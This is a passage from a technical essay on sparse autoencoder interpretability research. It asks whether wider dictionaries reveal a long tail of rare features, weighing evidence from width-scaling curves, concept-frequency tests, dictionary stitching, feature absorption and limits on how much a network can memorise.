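The Gemma curve has three free parameters and is fitted to only a handful of dictionaries, which span a factor of 64 in width. Their L0s are only approximately equal. With so little data, a component of the error that falls slowly as width grows is hard to distinguish from a constant one.

A curve with no floor shows how hard. Take

FVU = 0.247 · (m/16,384)^(−0.04) + 0.064 · (m/16,384)^(−0.48)

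whose first term falls at the rate that Gao and colleagues measured for Gaussian noise. This curve, which is an illustration and not a published fit, stays within 0.002 of the Gemma fit at all four widths in the table. The two separate only much later. At a billion latents, the published fit gives an FVU of 0.19 and the alternative gives 0.16.

Even a clear measurement of the slow part would not reveal its cause, because different causes can produce similar exponents. Gaussian noise produces an exponent of 0.04, as would an endless tail of rare features with a frequency exponent of 1.04, and hollow spheres produce about 0.05. The long-tail explanation is therefore compatible with a flat width curve, but only if feature frequencies fall at just the right rate. In that case, widening the dictionary would be an impractical way to reduce the error, since halving the slow part would require a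 dictionary tens of millions of times as wide.

### Undertrained wide dictionaries

Gao and colleagues found that wider dictionaries need more training tokens before their error stops improving. The number of tokens grows roughly as m^0.6 for GPT-2 small and m^0.65 for GPT-4, where m is the number of latents. At the GPT-4 rate, going from 65,536 latents to 16 million requires about 37 times as many tokens. They add that this trend has to steepen eventually, because otherwise the number of tokens each latent learns from would approach zero.

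If researchers stop training too early, the error of the widest dictionaries is too high, so the curve flattens at its right-hand end and the fitted floor is also too high. Dead latents have a similar effect, because counting them towards dictionary size makes the last increases in width look less effective than they were.

This matters especially for the long-tail explanation because rare features need the most training data. If a dictionary has room for them but too little data to learn them, the resulting error looks like a floor on the plot even though it comes from rare features, as the explanation claims. The obvious check is to train the widest dictionary several times longer and see whether its error falls. The flattening must have another cause only if the error barely falls.

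### The fixed-L0 confound

The most serious problem with the Gemma curve is that every dictionary on it has an L0 of about 60. As the billion-feature example showed, a fixed L0 can create a floor by itself, and it can also produce the gradual flattening before the floor. In that example, with a frequency exponent of 1, 21.3 active features per token and an L0 of 15, a dictionary of width 16,384 has latents for 10.3 of the active features on average. Few tokens have more than 15 active features with latents, so the dictionary captures about 10.2. Each fourfold increase in width adds latents for another 1.4 active features, but the number captured rises by only about 1.2, then 1.0, then 0.8, because more tokens exceed the limit of 15. The share of energy left unexplained falls from 52% to 38% at a million latents and then levels off near 30%. A curve fitted to these points would show shrinking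 steps and a floor, even though the data consist entirely of sparse features with an exponent of 1.

The true L0 of Gemma 2 9B at layer 20 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated a true L0 of around 200 for smaller models. If that estimate applies to Gemma, the L0 of its dictionaries is far below the true value. However, if 200 equally strong perpendicular features were active on each token, an L0 of 60 would leave 70% of the energy unexplained, nearly four times the fitted floor. So either the estimate does not apply to Gemma, or the strongest features on each token account for most of the energy, or single latents represent several features at once. Setting L0 too low is known to produce such combined latents, which make extrapolation harder because a wider dictionary has room for more of them.

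Gao and colleagues also found that, with L0 fixed at 32, larger language models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly with width. Larger models may represent more rare features, as the long-tail explanation suggests, but they may also have more features active at once. Tokens late in a passage were harder to reconstruct than early ones, and Gao and colleagues suspect that more features are active there. Their passages were only 64 tokens long, so a limit on L0 might increase the error even more on longer text.

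To test whether a shortage of active latents contributes to the floor, one can measure width curves at several values of L0 and see whether the floor drops. In OpenAI's law for GPT-4, raising L0 from 32 to 512 lowers the floor surprisingly little, from 0.20 to 0.16. If the shortage were the only cause and all features were equally strong, a floor of 0.20 at an L0 of 32 would mean about 40 active features per token, and the floor would vanish at an L0 of 40.

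Features of unequal strength could produce a slower decline. But they would match the law only if each token had hundreds of weakly active features beyond the strong ones, and a sum of that many small contributions is hard to distinguish from a dense component. A dense component would also produce a gradual fall with no clear stopping point. The GPT-4 result is therefore stronger evidence against the long-tail explanation than the Gemma fit, although it is subject to the same doubts about the floor's exact height.

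Researchers can't settle the question by raising L0 indefinitely. As L0 approaches the number of dimensions, reconstruction becomes trivial, because the ordinary coordinate directions are enough to reconstruct any activation. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues saw many latents fire on a large share of tokens once L0 reached 512, and the scaling trends broke down. A low error in that range is little evidence about sparse features. L0 has to be high enough to include the real features but low enough to keep the dictionary sparse, and nobody knows exactly where either limit falls.

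### What FVU hides

Even a well-measured width curve can be misleading about how much is missing if the model has massive activations. Delisle and Tan call the variance outside the dominant direction "content variance". Their Qwen-2.5-7B dictionaries, with 14,336 latents and an L0 of 64, explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the content variance, so total FVU understated the content error by a factor of about 890. A width curve in total FVU would be so close to zero that the method would appear to have succeeded completely.

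The shape of such a curve can still be right. If every dictionary reproduces the dominant direction equally well, correcting for that direction multiplies all the points by the same number. This raises the floor but doesn't change α or the share of the remaining error that more latents could remove.

The correction is small for the two curves discussed here. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries that Delisle and Tan checked, content FVU was typically 1.02 to 1.05 times total FVU, which would raise the Gemma floor from 0.186 to at most about 0.195. The ratio was similar for OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries because their designers had scaled every activation to the same size. Without that scaling, the ratio for one dictionary was 10.9. Gao and colleagues scaled GPT-4's activations in the same way, so their law probably needs little correction too.

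Newer collections need more care. For Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in 2025, the typical ratio is 2.1, so plotting its dictionaries with the older ones could make a difference in measurement look like a difference in the error. For Qwen Scope, a 2026 collection, the typical ratio is 98.8. Its makers removed tokens with extreme activations before training. When Delisle and Tan also removed such tokens from the evaluation, at layers where the ratio had been between 92 and 220, the ratio fell to about 1.03.

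Massive activations also use up active latents. On the tokens where they occur, about 63 of the 64 active latents in a standard dictionary pointed partly along the dominant direction in three of the models. Delisle and Tan therefore subtracted this direction before training and added it back afterwards. At the same L0, content error fell by 33.9% in the Qwen model, from 33% to about 22% of the content variance, and by 0.8–4.9% in the others. A third of the Qwen error was thus neither a long tail nor a dense component, since the same number of latents could remove it. The remaining error could still be either. With so few latents and only 5 million training tokens, these dictionaries can't show what level the error would reach in larger ones.

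FVU also doesn't measure how the network uses the part of the activations that the dictionary misses. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of their 16-million-latent dictionary, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from setting the activations to zero. The unexplained part, whatever it consists of, matters a good deal for the model's predictions.

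A more recent width sweep tested whether wider dictionaries are more useful for recognising concepts. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire on the website of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b with widths from 32,768 to 524,288, all with a target L0 of 100. Each was tested on how well a few of its latents could sort text in 113 classification tasks. The scores ranged only from 0.775 to 0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, with no clear trend as width increased sixteenfold. A classifier with access to the full activations scored 0.926.

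If the dictionaries fell short because they lacked latents for these concepts, wider dictionaries should have closed some of the gap. The result is mild evidence against rarity as the reason, but the test could not reliably detect differences below 0.028, and the widest dictionaries were probably undertrained. Training used at most 909 million tokens, while dictionaries of 65,536 latents in one of Gao and colleagues' sweeps needed 2 to 8 billion to converge, depending on the learning rate.

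The same dictionaries did much worse on tokens at the start of a passage, where activations are unusually large. Their error there was 8 times that on ordinary tokens at the smallest width and training budget, and more than 2,000 times at the largest width with the two largest budgets. These tokens are not rare features in the sense of the long-tail explanation, although Chanind-goodfire calls them rare inputs. Every passage begins with one, but the training data excluded them. Low-precision arithmetic during training also made the errors larger, although they grew with width at full precision too. The website also describes training a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents on a single GPU, but only for 200 steps, and gives no measurement of its quality.

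## Checking known concepts against their frequency

A width curve combines the error from everything in the activations, so it cannot show whether rare concepts lack latents. A more direct test starts with a list of concepts the model demonstrably knows. Researchers look for a latent that responds to each concept, then check whether the concepts without one are the ones that rarely occur in text. The long-tail explanation predicts that they are, and that wider dictionaries have latents for rarer concepts.

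### The Claude 3 Sonnet study

Templeton and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in May 2024 and reissued as a preprint in May 2026. They trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Each had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance. The wider dictionaries had many dead latents:

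| Width | Dead latents | Live latents | One over the number of live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | Once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | Once in 12 million tokens |

They looked for a concept by giving the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and noting the five latents that fired most strongly on its last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent fires on. A human rater read the explanations and judged whether any named the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to. An explanation that gave Feynman as one example of a mid-twentieth-century physicist did not count, while one that added "especially Richard Feynman" barely counted.

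Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the widest dictionary. They took this as a sign that the model has many more features than they had found, and that larger dictionaries might extract them.

Scaling Monosemanticity also measured how a concept's frequency affects whether a dictionary has a latent for it, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. The concepts ranged from common to very rare, and each could be expressed by a single word with little ambiguity. Their frequencies were estimated by searching for each word, with a space on either side, in a dataset that stood in for the dictionaries' training data. Common elements almost always had a latent, while those that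 appeared rarely or never did not.

In all three dictionaries, a concept was more than 50% likely to have a latent once its frequency passed a threshold slightly below one over the number of live latents. For the widest dictionary, that threshold is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. It was similar in all four categories. When the researchers multiplied the frequencies by each dictionary's number of live latents, the three curves roughly coincided, rising in an S-shape from rare concepts to common ones.

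### What the threshold implies

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern comes from Zipf's law, under which the n-th most common item occurs about 1/n as often as the most common one. Michaud and colleagues cite the result to support their model, in which a dictionary learns features in order of frequency. If both ideas are right, the rarest feature in a dictionary with n live latents has a firing frequency of roughly 1/n.

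The threshold also gives a rough estimate of the frequency exponent, s. The widest dictionary has about 11 times as many live latents as the narrowest, so the model predicts that its threshold is lower by a factor of 11 to the power of s, which is about 5 for an exponent of 0.7, 11 for 1 and 24 for 1.3. The match between the rescaled curves favours an exponent near 1 but doesn't firmly exclude 0.7 or 1.3, because either would shift the widest dictionary's curve by only about a factor of two, which is small on a logarithmic scale. Still, an exponent of 1 suits the long-tail explanation better than the 1.32 implied by the width curve for Gemma 2 9B.

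This estimate assumes that the number of latents sets the threshold, but the dead latents cast doubt on that. The widest dictionary had some 22 million of them, although the 10-million-token test may have counted some working latents for very rare features as dead. If rare concepts had lacked only room, training could have used the dead latents for them. The training data may instead have contained too few examples of the rarer concepts for the dictionary to learn them. Templeton and colleagues chose the length of the longest run with a scaling analysis in which the recommended number of training steps grows with width. A threshold that depended on the amount of data would then also have fallen as the dictionaries got wider, and it could have looked much like one set by the number of latents.

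### The cost of reaching rarer concepts

If the threshold continues to follow the number of live latents, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. That is about 85 times as many as the widest dictionary had. If 65% of latents still died, the dictionary would need nearly three billion latents in total.

A wider dictionary takes more compute per training example, and Templeton and colleagues also expect the number of examples needed to grow in proportion to the number of features learned. Total compute would then grow with the square of the width, as in the earlier illustration. Reaching the hundredfold larger set of features in Olah's San Francisco estimate would take a dictionary a hundred times wider and about ten thousand times as much compute.

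Reducing the overall error may take less compute than the square of the dictionary's width suggests. At the rate Gao and colleagues measured for GPT-4's dictionaries, making a dictionary 100 times wider takes about 2,000 times as much compute, rather than 10,000. But they measured when the total error stops improving, which depends most on common features. Latents for the rarest concepts probably need more data.

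A dictionary with a billion latents would also be far larger than the network. For Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, the encoder and decoder would hold about 7.2 trillion parameters, some 800 times as many as the network has, and would cover only one layer.

A network is typically trained on far more examples of a rare concept than its dictionary is. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a recent model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about 15,000 times in that much text, but about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used for their 16-million-latent dictionary. So a network could plausibly have features that its dictionaries had almost no chance to learn.

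How much more energy a wider dictionary captures depends on the exponent. In the earlier billion-feature example, widening the dictionary from ten million to a hundred million latents takes about a hundred times the compute. The wider dictionary captures another 11% of the energy if the exponent is 1, but only another 0.3% if it is 1.3.

### What a missing latent shows

Claude 3 Sonnet and its dictionaries were trained on very similar mixtures of text, so a concept that was rare for one was rare for the other. Templeton and colleagues say they can't tell which of the two frequencies matters. The network may have a feature for an obscure element that the dictionary missed, as the long-tail explanation holds. Or the element may have appeared too rarely in the network's training text for a feature to form, in which case the dictionary missed nothing. The researchers confirmed that the model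 had learned the London boroughs, but they describe no similar check for the elements, cities, animals and foods. Training a second dictionary on text in which the rare concepts are common would distinguish the two possibilities.

A model may clearly know a concept without having a separate feature for it. Like New York City in the earlier example, a borough could be represented by a combination of more general features, such as "London", "local government" and a part of the city. The test checks only whether the autoencoder has a latent for the concept. To distinguish a combination from a feature that is missing from the autoencoder, one would also have to measure the reconstruction error on tokens that mention the concept, which should be unusually high only if a feature is missing.

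*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of image models, has the same ambiguity. It matches latents to labelled attributes in bird photographs. For "purple underparts", none of the four images retrieved through the matched latent showed the attribute. The paper attributes this to rarity, since very few of the birds have purple underparts and the dictionary had too few examples to learn from. That may be right, but purple underparts are also a combination of a colour and a body part, so the network may never have needed a separate feature for them.

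That paper also describes a control that matters when comparing dictionaries of different widths. A wider dictionary has more latents that might match a concept by chance, so its matching score rises even without training. Subtracting the score of an untrained dictionary corrects for this. On one image model, the corrected score of one type of dictionary peaked at 512 latents and then fell, while another type was still improving at 4,096. Templeton and colleagues instead limited chance matches by examining only five latents per concept, regardless of dictionary width.

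Their procedure probably also missed some latents. It counted a concept as missing if the concept's latent fired more weakly than five general ones, or if Claude described the latent too vaguely. Vague descriptions may be more common for obscure concepts, which would exaggerate the effect of frequency. The frequencies are approximate too. The researchers note that a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal, and a search for a word between two spaces misses it before a comma or full stop. A latent may also fire on descriptions that never use the word, as many of the dictionaries' latents for countries do. These errors make the threshold less precise, but they are unlikely to create such a consistent shift across three dictionaries.

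The test's main weakness as evidence for the long-tail explanation is that it doesn't measure how much of the error comes from concepts without latents. If the 13 or so London boroughs without latents each came up once in 12 million tokens, about one token in a million would mention one of them. Concepts this rare could account for much of the error only if there were an immense number of them.

Suppose that feature frequencies follow a power law with an exponent of 1, that all features are perpendicular and equally strong, and that the widest dictionary perfectly reproduces the 12 million most common ones. Suppose also that these account for 65% of the variance, the minimum that Templeton and colleagues report. By a rough calculation, the network would need about 1.1 billion features in total for those missing from the dictionary to make up half of the remaining 35%, and about 100 billion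 for them to make up all of it. With an exponent of 1.3, no number of features would be enough for either.

The first of these totals is close to Olah's estimate and would be just enough to support the long-tail explanation. But the calculation doesn't allow for other errors in those features, and these dictionaries were trained with a sparsity penalty that shrinks every activation. Some of the 35% must therefore be error that the dictionaries introduced.

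### How often latents fire

Because so much depends on the exponent, it would help to measure it directly. The features are unknown, so researchers measure how often latents fire instead. Their results differ widely:

- The exponents of 0.74 and 0.57 that Michaud and colleagues measured for two Gemma Scope dictionaries come from counting the tokens on which each latent fires.
- Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on models that search for documents. The number of documents in which each latent fires roughly follows Zipf's law, closely enough for a standard search formula designed for words to work on latents.
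- Han, Park and Seo (2026), in *Visual Words Meet BM25*, found exponents from 1.20 to 2.32 on seven sets of images, with a dictionary of 18,432 latents for an image model. A power law fitted all seven well, explaining 92–97% of the variation on a logarithmic scale.

Much of this disagreement may come from how frequency is counted. A latent that fires on one token in a hundred appears in almost every document of a thousand tokens, so counting documents makes the common latents look more alike in frequency than they are. Han and colleagues count images, each of which the model divides into 729 patches. About 3,100 latents fire somewhere in a typical image, but Han and colleagues keep only the 16 with the greatest total activation. This leaves between 527 and 3,240 latents in use, depending on the image set. The filter discards most of the rare activity that matters here and probably makes the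 exponents steeper.

Han and colleagues describe exponents above 1 as more heavy-tailed than natural language, meaning that some latents are used much more than others. With a steep exponent, the rare latents contribute less in total to the reconstruction error, although "heavy-tailed" suggests they would contribute more.

Even a perfect count of latents would be poor evidence about features. Michaud and colleagues name three ways in which the two can differ:

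- If several latents cover one feature manifold, a common feature looks like many rarer ones. A circle that is active on 1% of tokens and has 100 latents spread evenly around it could appear as 100 latents that each fire on about 0.01% of tokens.
- If latents stand for combinations, such as "red triangle", they fire less often than the features they combine.
- If a specific latent absorbs a general one, the general latent fires less often than its feature.

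The first and third of these tend to make the distribution of latents flatter than that of the features. The exponents of 0.57 and 0.74 may therefore be too low, and so support the long-tail explanation less than they appear to. An L0 that is too small could have the opposite effect, because it encourages latents that fire for several features at once.

Latent statistics also depend on how researchers train the dictionary. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million latents from six models for those that respond to just one word and its variants. By their main measure, such latents were 46 times as common in a Gemma Scope collection as in a similar one for Llama. The two collections were trained on different networks, and a conversion step in the Llama dictionaries made these latents harder to detect, so the true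 gap may be much smaller. But the effects of removing such a latent also differed between families of dictionaries trained on the same network.

The researchers also found that about two thirds of the single-word latents were for words of middling frequency, ranked between 1,000 and 10,000, which is 2.5 times the baseline share. They rejected the idea that dictionaries allocate these latents in proportion to word frequency. One possible reason is that very common words appear in so many contexts that dictionaries divide them among several latents. Frequency may thus determine whether a concept has any latent, but not how many it has or how specific they are.

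### How many features a network could hold

Another test of the long-tail explanation is whether a network has room for all the features the explanation requires. Geometry sets almost no limit, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. That number also depends heavily on how much overlap is allowed. By a standard estimate for random directions, 3,584 dimensions can hold at least 8,000 directions if no two may overlap by more than 0.1 (where 1 means identical), about 570 million if the limit is 0.15, and nearly 4 quadrillion if it is 0.2.

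The network must also be able to distinguish active features from inactive ones. Shi and colleagues review how many dimensions this takes when up to k of n features are active at once. For a suitable set of directions, a method that searches for the sparsest explanation needs a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k). A single linear readout that works for every combination needs nearly k² log n. Both depend much more on the number of active features than on the total. With 100 features active at once, increasing the total from a million to a billion multiplies the required dimensions by about 1.75 for the sparse search and 1.5 for the linear readout. Rare features add little to the number active at once, so a network can represent a great many of them.

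Computing features is harder than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit for networks that must be able to compute any task in a certain family of yes-or-no functions. Such a network with d dimensions can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features. For 3,584 dimensions, this is between one and two million, up to an unknown constant factor. Some existing dictionaries have more latents than this estimate, but the limit may not apply to them, because computing one particular set of features can be easier than being able to compute every task in the family.

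The tightest limits come from how much a network can memorise. To learn a feature for a particular café, a network has to store facts about that café in its weights. Morris and colleagues measured how much a network can store by training small language models on random sequences of tokens. These sequences have no patterns to learn and their information content is known exactly, so any reduction in the bits needed to describe them using the model must come from memorisation. As the dataset grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

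These models had at most about 7 million parameters, so applying the figure to large networks is a long extrapolation. The figure also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for models that memorised random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters.

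To turn bits into features, suppose that each feature costs at least 30 bits, which is what it takes to pick out one item among a billion. If a network used its entire memory for such features, it could hold this many:

| Network size | At 0.78 bits per parameter | At 2 bits | At 3.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 0.2 billion | 0.6 billion | 1.1 billion |
| 70 billion parameters | 1.8 billion | 4.7 billion | 8.4 billion |

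The real numbers should be lower, because a network also has to store grammar and general knowledge, and it needs more than 30 bits per feature to make use of it. A billion memorised features is therefore about the most that a 9-billion-parameter network could hold, though a larger network might hold that many.

Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, but the model could plausibly have a billion features, enough to explain half of its dictionary's error in the calculation above. The 100 billion features needed to explain all of the error are much less plausible. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, storing them would take more than 800 billion parameters, with no room for anything else. For Gemma 2 9B, extrapolating the width curve to zero took about 15 trillion latents. If each represented a separate feature, the network would have about 0.002 bits of memory per feature.

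Features need not take 30 bits each if they follow from more general ones by a rule. For example, a network that represents colours and shapes can also represent every coloured shape without memorising each one. But if the activations add the general features together, a dictionary with latents for those features can reconstruct the combination, so no feature is missing from the dictionary. Such combinations support the rare-feature explanation only if the network gives each one a new direction of its own.

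## Telling new features from split ones

A wider dictionary has more latents by design, so the extra latents alone are not evidence of a long tail. The long-tail explanation holds only if many of the added latents represent features the narrower dictionary lacked. Some instead divide up something the narrower dictionary already represented, which researchers call feature splitting.

The three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet contain examples of both split and new features. The narrowest has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the widest has eleven, which are more specific and point in similar directions. The two wider dictionaries also have a group of latents for earthquakes, but none of the nearest latents in the narrowest dictionary seems related to earthquakes.

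San Francisco latents thus multiplied at about the same rate as live latents overall. If every latent had split at that rate, the widest dictionary would cover no subjects missing from the narrowest. The earthquake latents show that at least some subjects were new, but Templeton and colleagues did not count how often wider dictionaries split existing latents and how often they added new subjects.

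A latent that results from splitting can still capture something new. For instance, the widest dictionary has a latent for Alcatraz. A general San Francisco latent may also fire on mentions of the island, but if the network also represents Alcatraz with its own direction, a dictionary with only the general latent is missing a feature. Telling new features from split ones therefore requires measuring what each added latent contributes to the reconstruction, not just sorting latents by subject.

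### Stitching dictionaries together

Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, did this for eight dictionaries trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. Their main comparison is between the two narrowest, with 768 and 1,536 latents. They took each latent of the wider dictionary in turn and followed three steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between its direction and every direction in the narrower dictionary (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), and keep the highest value.
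2. Add the latent to the narrower dictionary and change nothing else, so that the reconstruction becomes x̂ + fᵢ(x)dᵢ.
3. Measure whether the average squared error rises or falls.

If the error falls, the latent adds information that the narrower dictionary was missing. If it rises, the narrower dictionary already represented most of the same information, and the new sum includes it twice.

| Highest similarity to a latent in the narrower dictionary | Error falls | Error rises |
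|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

Bussmann and Leask call the 657 dissimilar latents "novel" and the other 879 "reconstruction" latents. By this count, 43% of the wider dictionary's latents are novel, although they give about 35% in their summary. They describe the cut-off of 0.7 as somewhat arbitrary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) also uses 0.7 for GPT-2, but uses 0.4 for a pair of Gemma Scope dictionaries.

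One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latent in the narrower dictionary fires on words such as "suggest" and "note", and the similarity is only 0.35. Doubling the width lowered the error by 0.77 where the "make sure" latent fires and by 0.48 elsewhere. The novel latents show a similar pattern on average, which fits the prediction that a wider dictionary improves most on the tokens where its new latents fire. The drop elsewhere does not count against the prediction, because other new latents were firing there.

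Novel latents account for only part of the improvement. Adding all 657 to the narrower dictionary lowered its error by almost 10%, whereas the 1,536-latent dictionary has 18% less error than the narrower one. Leask and colleagues made up the difference by swapping latents. They linked every pair of latents from the two dictionaries whose similarity was above the cut-off, then replaced each linked group of narrow latents with its counterparts from the wider dictionary. They alternated the two operations to go from 768 latents to 12,288 in four doublings. On average, adding novel latents raised L0, swapping lowered it, and both reduced the error.

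Roughly half of the improvement from the first doubling therefore came from better or finer versions of latents that the narrower dictionary already had. Features missing from the narrower dictionary may be partly responsible for this half too. Shi and colleagues describe an effect called hedging, in which a dictionary with too few latents merges correlated features into one latent. Widening the dictionary can then correct old latents as well as add new ones.

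Bussmann and Leask also built combined dictionaries, starting with the narrowest dictionary and going through the wider ones in order. They added only latents whose similarity to everything collected so far was below 0.7. The sizes they report imply that 43% of the latents were novel at width 1,536, about 42% over the next three dictionaries, and about 40% over the two after that (24,576 and 49,152 latents). The share of novel latents stayed nearly constant, as one would expect if there is a long tail.

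However, these latents are not rare. The first 657 raised L0 from 35.2 to 53.1, so each fires on about one token in 37 on average. The next 9,000 or so raised it to 109.7, or about one token in 160 for each latent. A few very active latents could dominate these averages, but the "make sure" latent is clearly more typical of this group than a latent for a San Francisco coffee shop would be. By comparison, Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries had latents for concepts that occur once in several million tokens. Stitching shows that narrow dictionaries lack many common features. The long-tail explanation needs evidence from very large dictionaries, which Leask and colleagues acknowledge they did not study.

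### How absorption imitates a rare feature

Feature absorption makes the count of new features harder to interpret. A specific latent can take over part of a general one, which then stops firing where the specific latent does, as in the earlier example of mathematics and algebra. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues studied this using the first letters of words, because the right answer is always known. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier directly on the activations and compared it with the best-matching latent in each of many Gemma Scope dictionaries. No dictionary did as well as the classifier. Dictionaries with a low L0 tended to have letter latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many words. Those with a high L0 tended to have letter latents that missed fewer words but were wrong more often when they fired.

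*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on words starting with S but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" represents both the word and its first letter. A calculation shows why. Suppose the letter feature has strength 3 on this token, the word feature has strength 4, and their directions are perpendicular. Separate latents for the two features reconstruct the activation with two active latents and a sparsity penalty proportional to 3 + 4 = 7. A single latent that points along the sum reconstructs it equally well with a strength of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The single latent is better under either a penalty on total activity or a limit on the number of active latents.

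According to *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, this incentive exists whenever one concept implies another. *SAEBench* measures absorption by first finding the latent that best predicts a letter. It then adds latents as long as each improves the prediction by more than a set amount, and counts these as splits. Finally, it looks for words on which all of these latents fail to represent the letter while some other latent does. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison of many dictionaries in which average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and increased with both width and sparsity. Absorption is therefore most common in the wide, sparse dictionaries that researchers would use to look for rare features.

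Part of an absorbing latent's direction represents a common feature, so counting the latent as entirely new overstates what a narrower dictionary lacked. It looks like the latent of a rare feature because it is specific, rarely fires and has no exact counterpart in the narrower dictionary.

The insertion test can also be wrong in the opposite way. Suppose a narrow dictionary reproduces a general feature of strength g perfectly but has no latent for a perpendicular, specific feature of strength s. The squared error is s². Inserting a single latent that represents both features, taken from a wider dictionary, adds the specific feature but counts the general one twice, so the squared error becomes g². The error falls only if s is greater than g, or equivalently if the new latent's similarity to the general one is below 1/√2, about 0.71.

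This calculation gives a meaning to the 0.7 cut-off that Bussmann and Leask chose by inspection. For latents of this kind, the test shows only whether more than half of the latent's energy is new. If 60% of the energy of an Alcatraz latent comes from "San Francisco" and 40% from a separate Alcatraz feature, inserting the latent raises the error from 40% of the energy to 60%. The test then classes it as a reconstruction latent, even though the narrower dictionary lacks the Alcatraz feature. Some of the 598 similar latents that raised the error may therefore contain features that the narrower dictionary lacks.

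### Latents made of other latents

Leask and colleagues used a second method to test whether the latents of a wide dictionary break down into simpler parts. They trained another sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary instead of activations. This meta-dictionary had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction.

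The results were often easy to interpret. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To test this more broadly, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents for one latent and asked it to pick the matching latent from five descriptions. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

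The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. A narrow dictionary can therefore approximate much of what the Einstein latent represents by combining several general latents. To that extent, the Einstein latent makes the description sparser without adding a feature, like the latents for coloured shapes in Smith's example.

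But the meta-dictionary explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, though that is far more than it could explain if they were random (roughly a tenth, by a crude estimate). The unexplained part of the Einstein direction might be a direction that the network uses only for Einstein, which is the kind of rare feature that the long-tail explanation requires. It might also be inaccuracy, since four meta-latents may be too few to describe a complicated combination. One could test this by adding only the unexplained part of each direction to a narrow dictionary. If the unexplained part of the Einstein direction represents a real feature, the error should decrease on text about Einstein.

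Combinations like these could keep appearing however wide a dictionary becomes. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), William Dorrell explains why a penalty on total activity has this effect. If two latents fire on the same activation, replacing them with one latent that points straight at it lowers the penalty without losing accuracy. When width is unlimited, one optimal dictionary therefore has a separate latent for every activation in the training data. Splitting stops on its own only if the data lie along a limited number of rays. In one of Dorrell's examples, the data form a cross in two dimensions, and the best dictionary uses 4 of its 30 latents, one for each arm. Real activations are sums of several features in varying proportions, so they lie along a great many rays.

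The strength of the penalty also affects how far splitting goes. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes a test on networks with 64 hidden neurons that had learned three simple tasks, which limited how many meaningful features they could have. When the penalty was 0.1 or more, the estimated number of features levelled off as dictionaries widened. At 0.01, it kept growing at every width tested, up to 16 times the number of neurons. A researcher who saw only the second result might conclude that the networks had an unlimited number of features.

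Jin and colleagues argue that split latents waste width that could go to new concepts. They added a penalty that discourages two latents with similar directions from sharing one concept. In dictionaries of 65,536 latents for Gemma-2-2B, this reduced both splitting and absorption compared with the same design without the penalty. The network's predictions from the reconstructed activations were about as good as before. If many important features had been absent for lack of room, freeing some width might have improved the reconstructions noticeably. This result is evidence against the long-tail explanation, but it is weak because measures like this one may not be sensitive to features that rarely fire.

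### Agreement between seeds

If latents correspond to features, two dictionaries trained on the same activations should contain mostly the same latents, even when their random seeds differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds in a dictionary with about 131,000 latents for one part of Llama 3 8B. TopK autoencoders were less consistent than those with ReLU and a sparsity penalty, even at equal sparsity.

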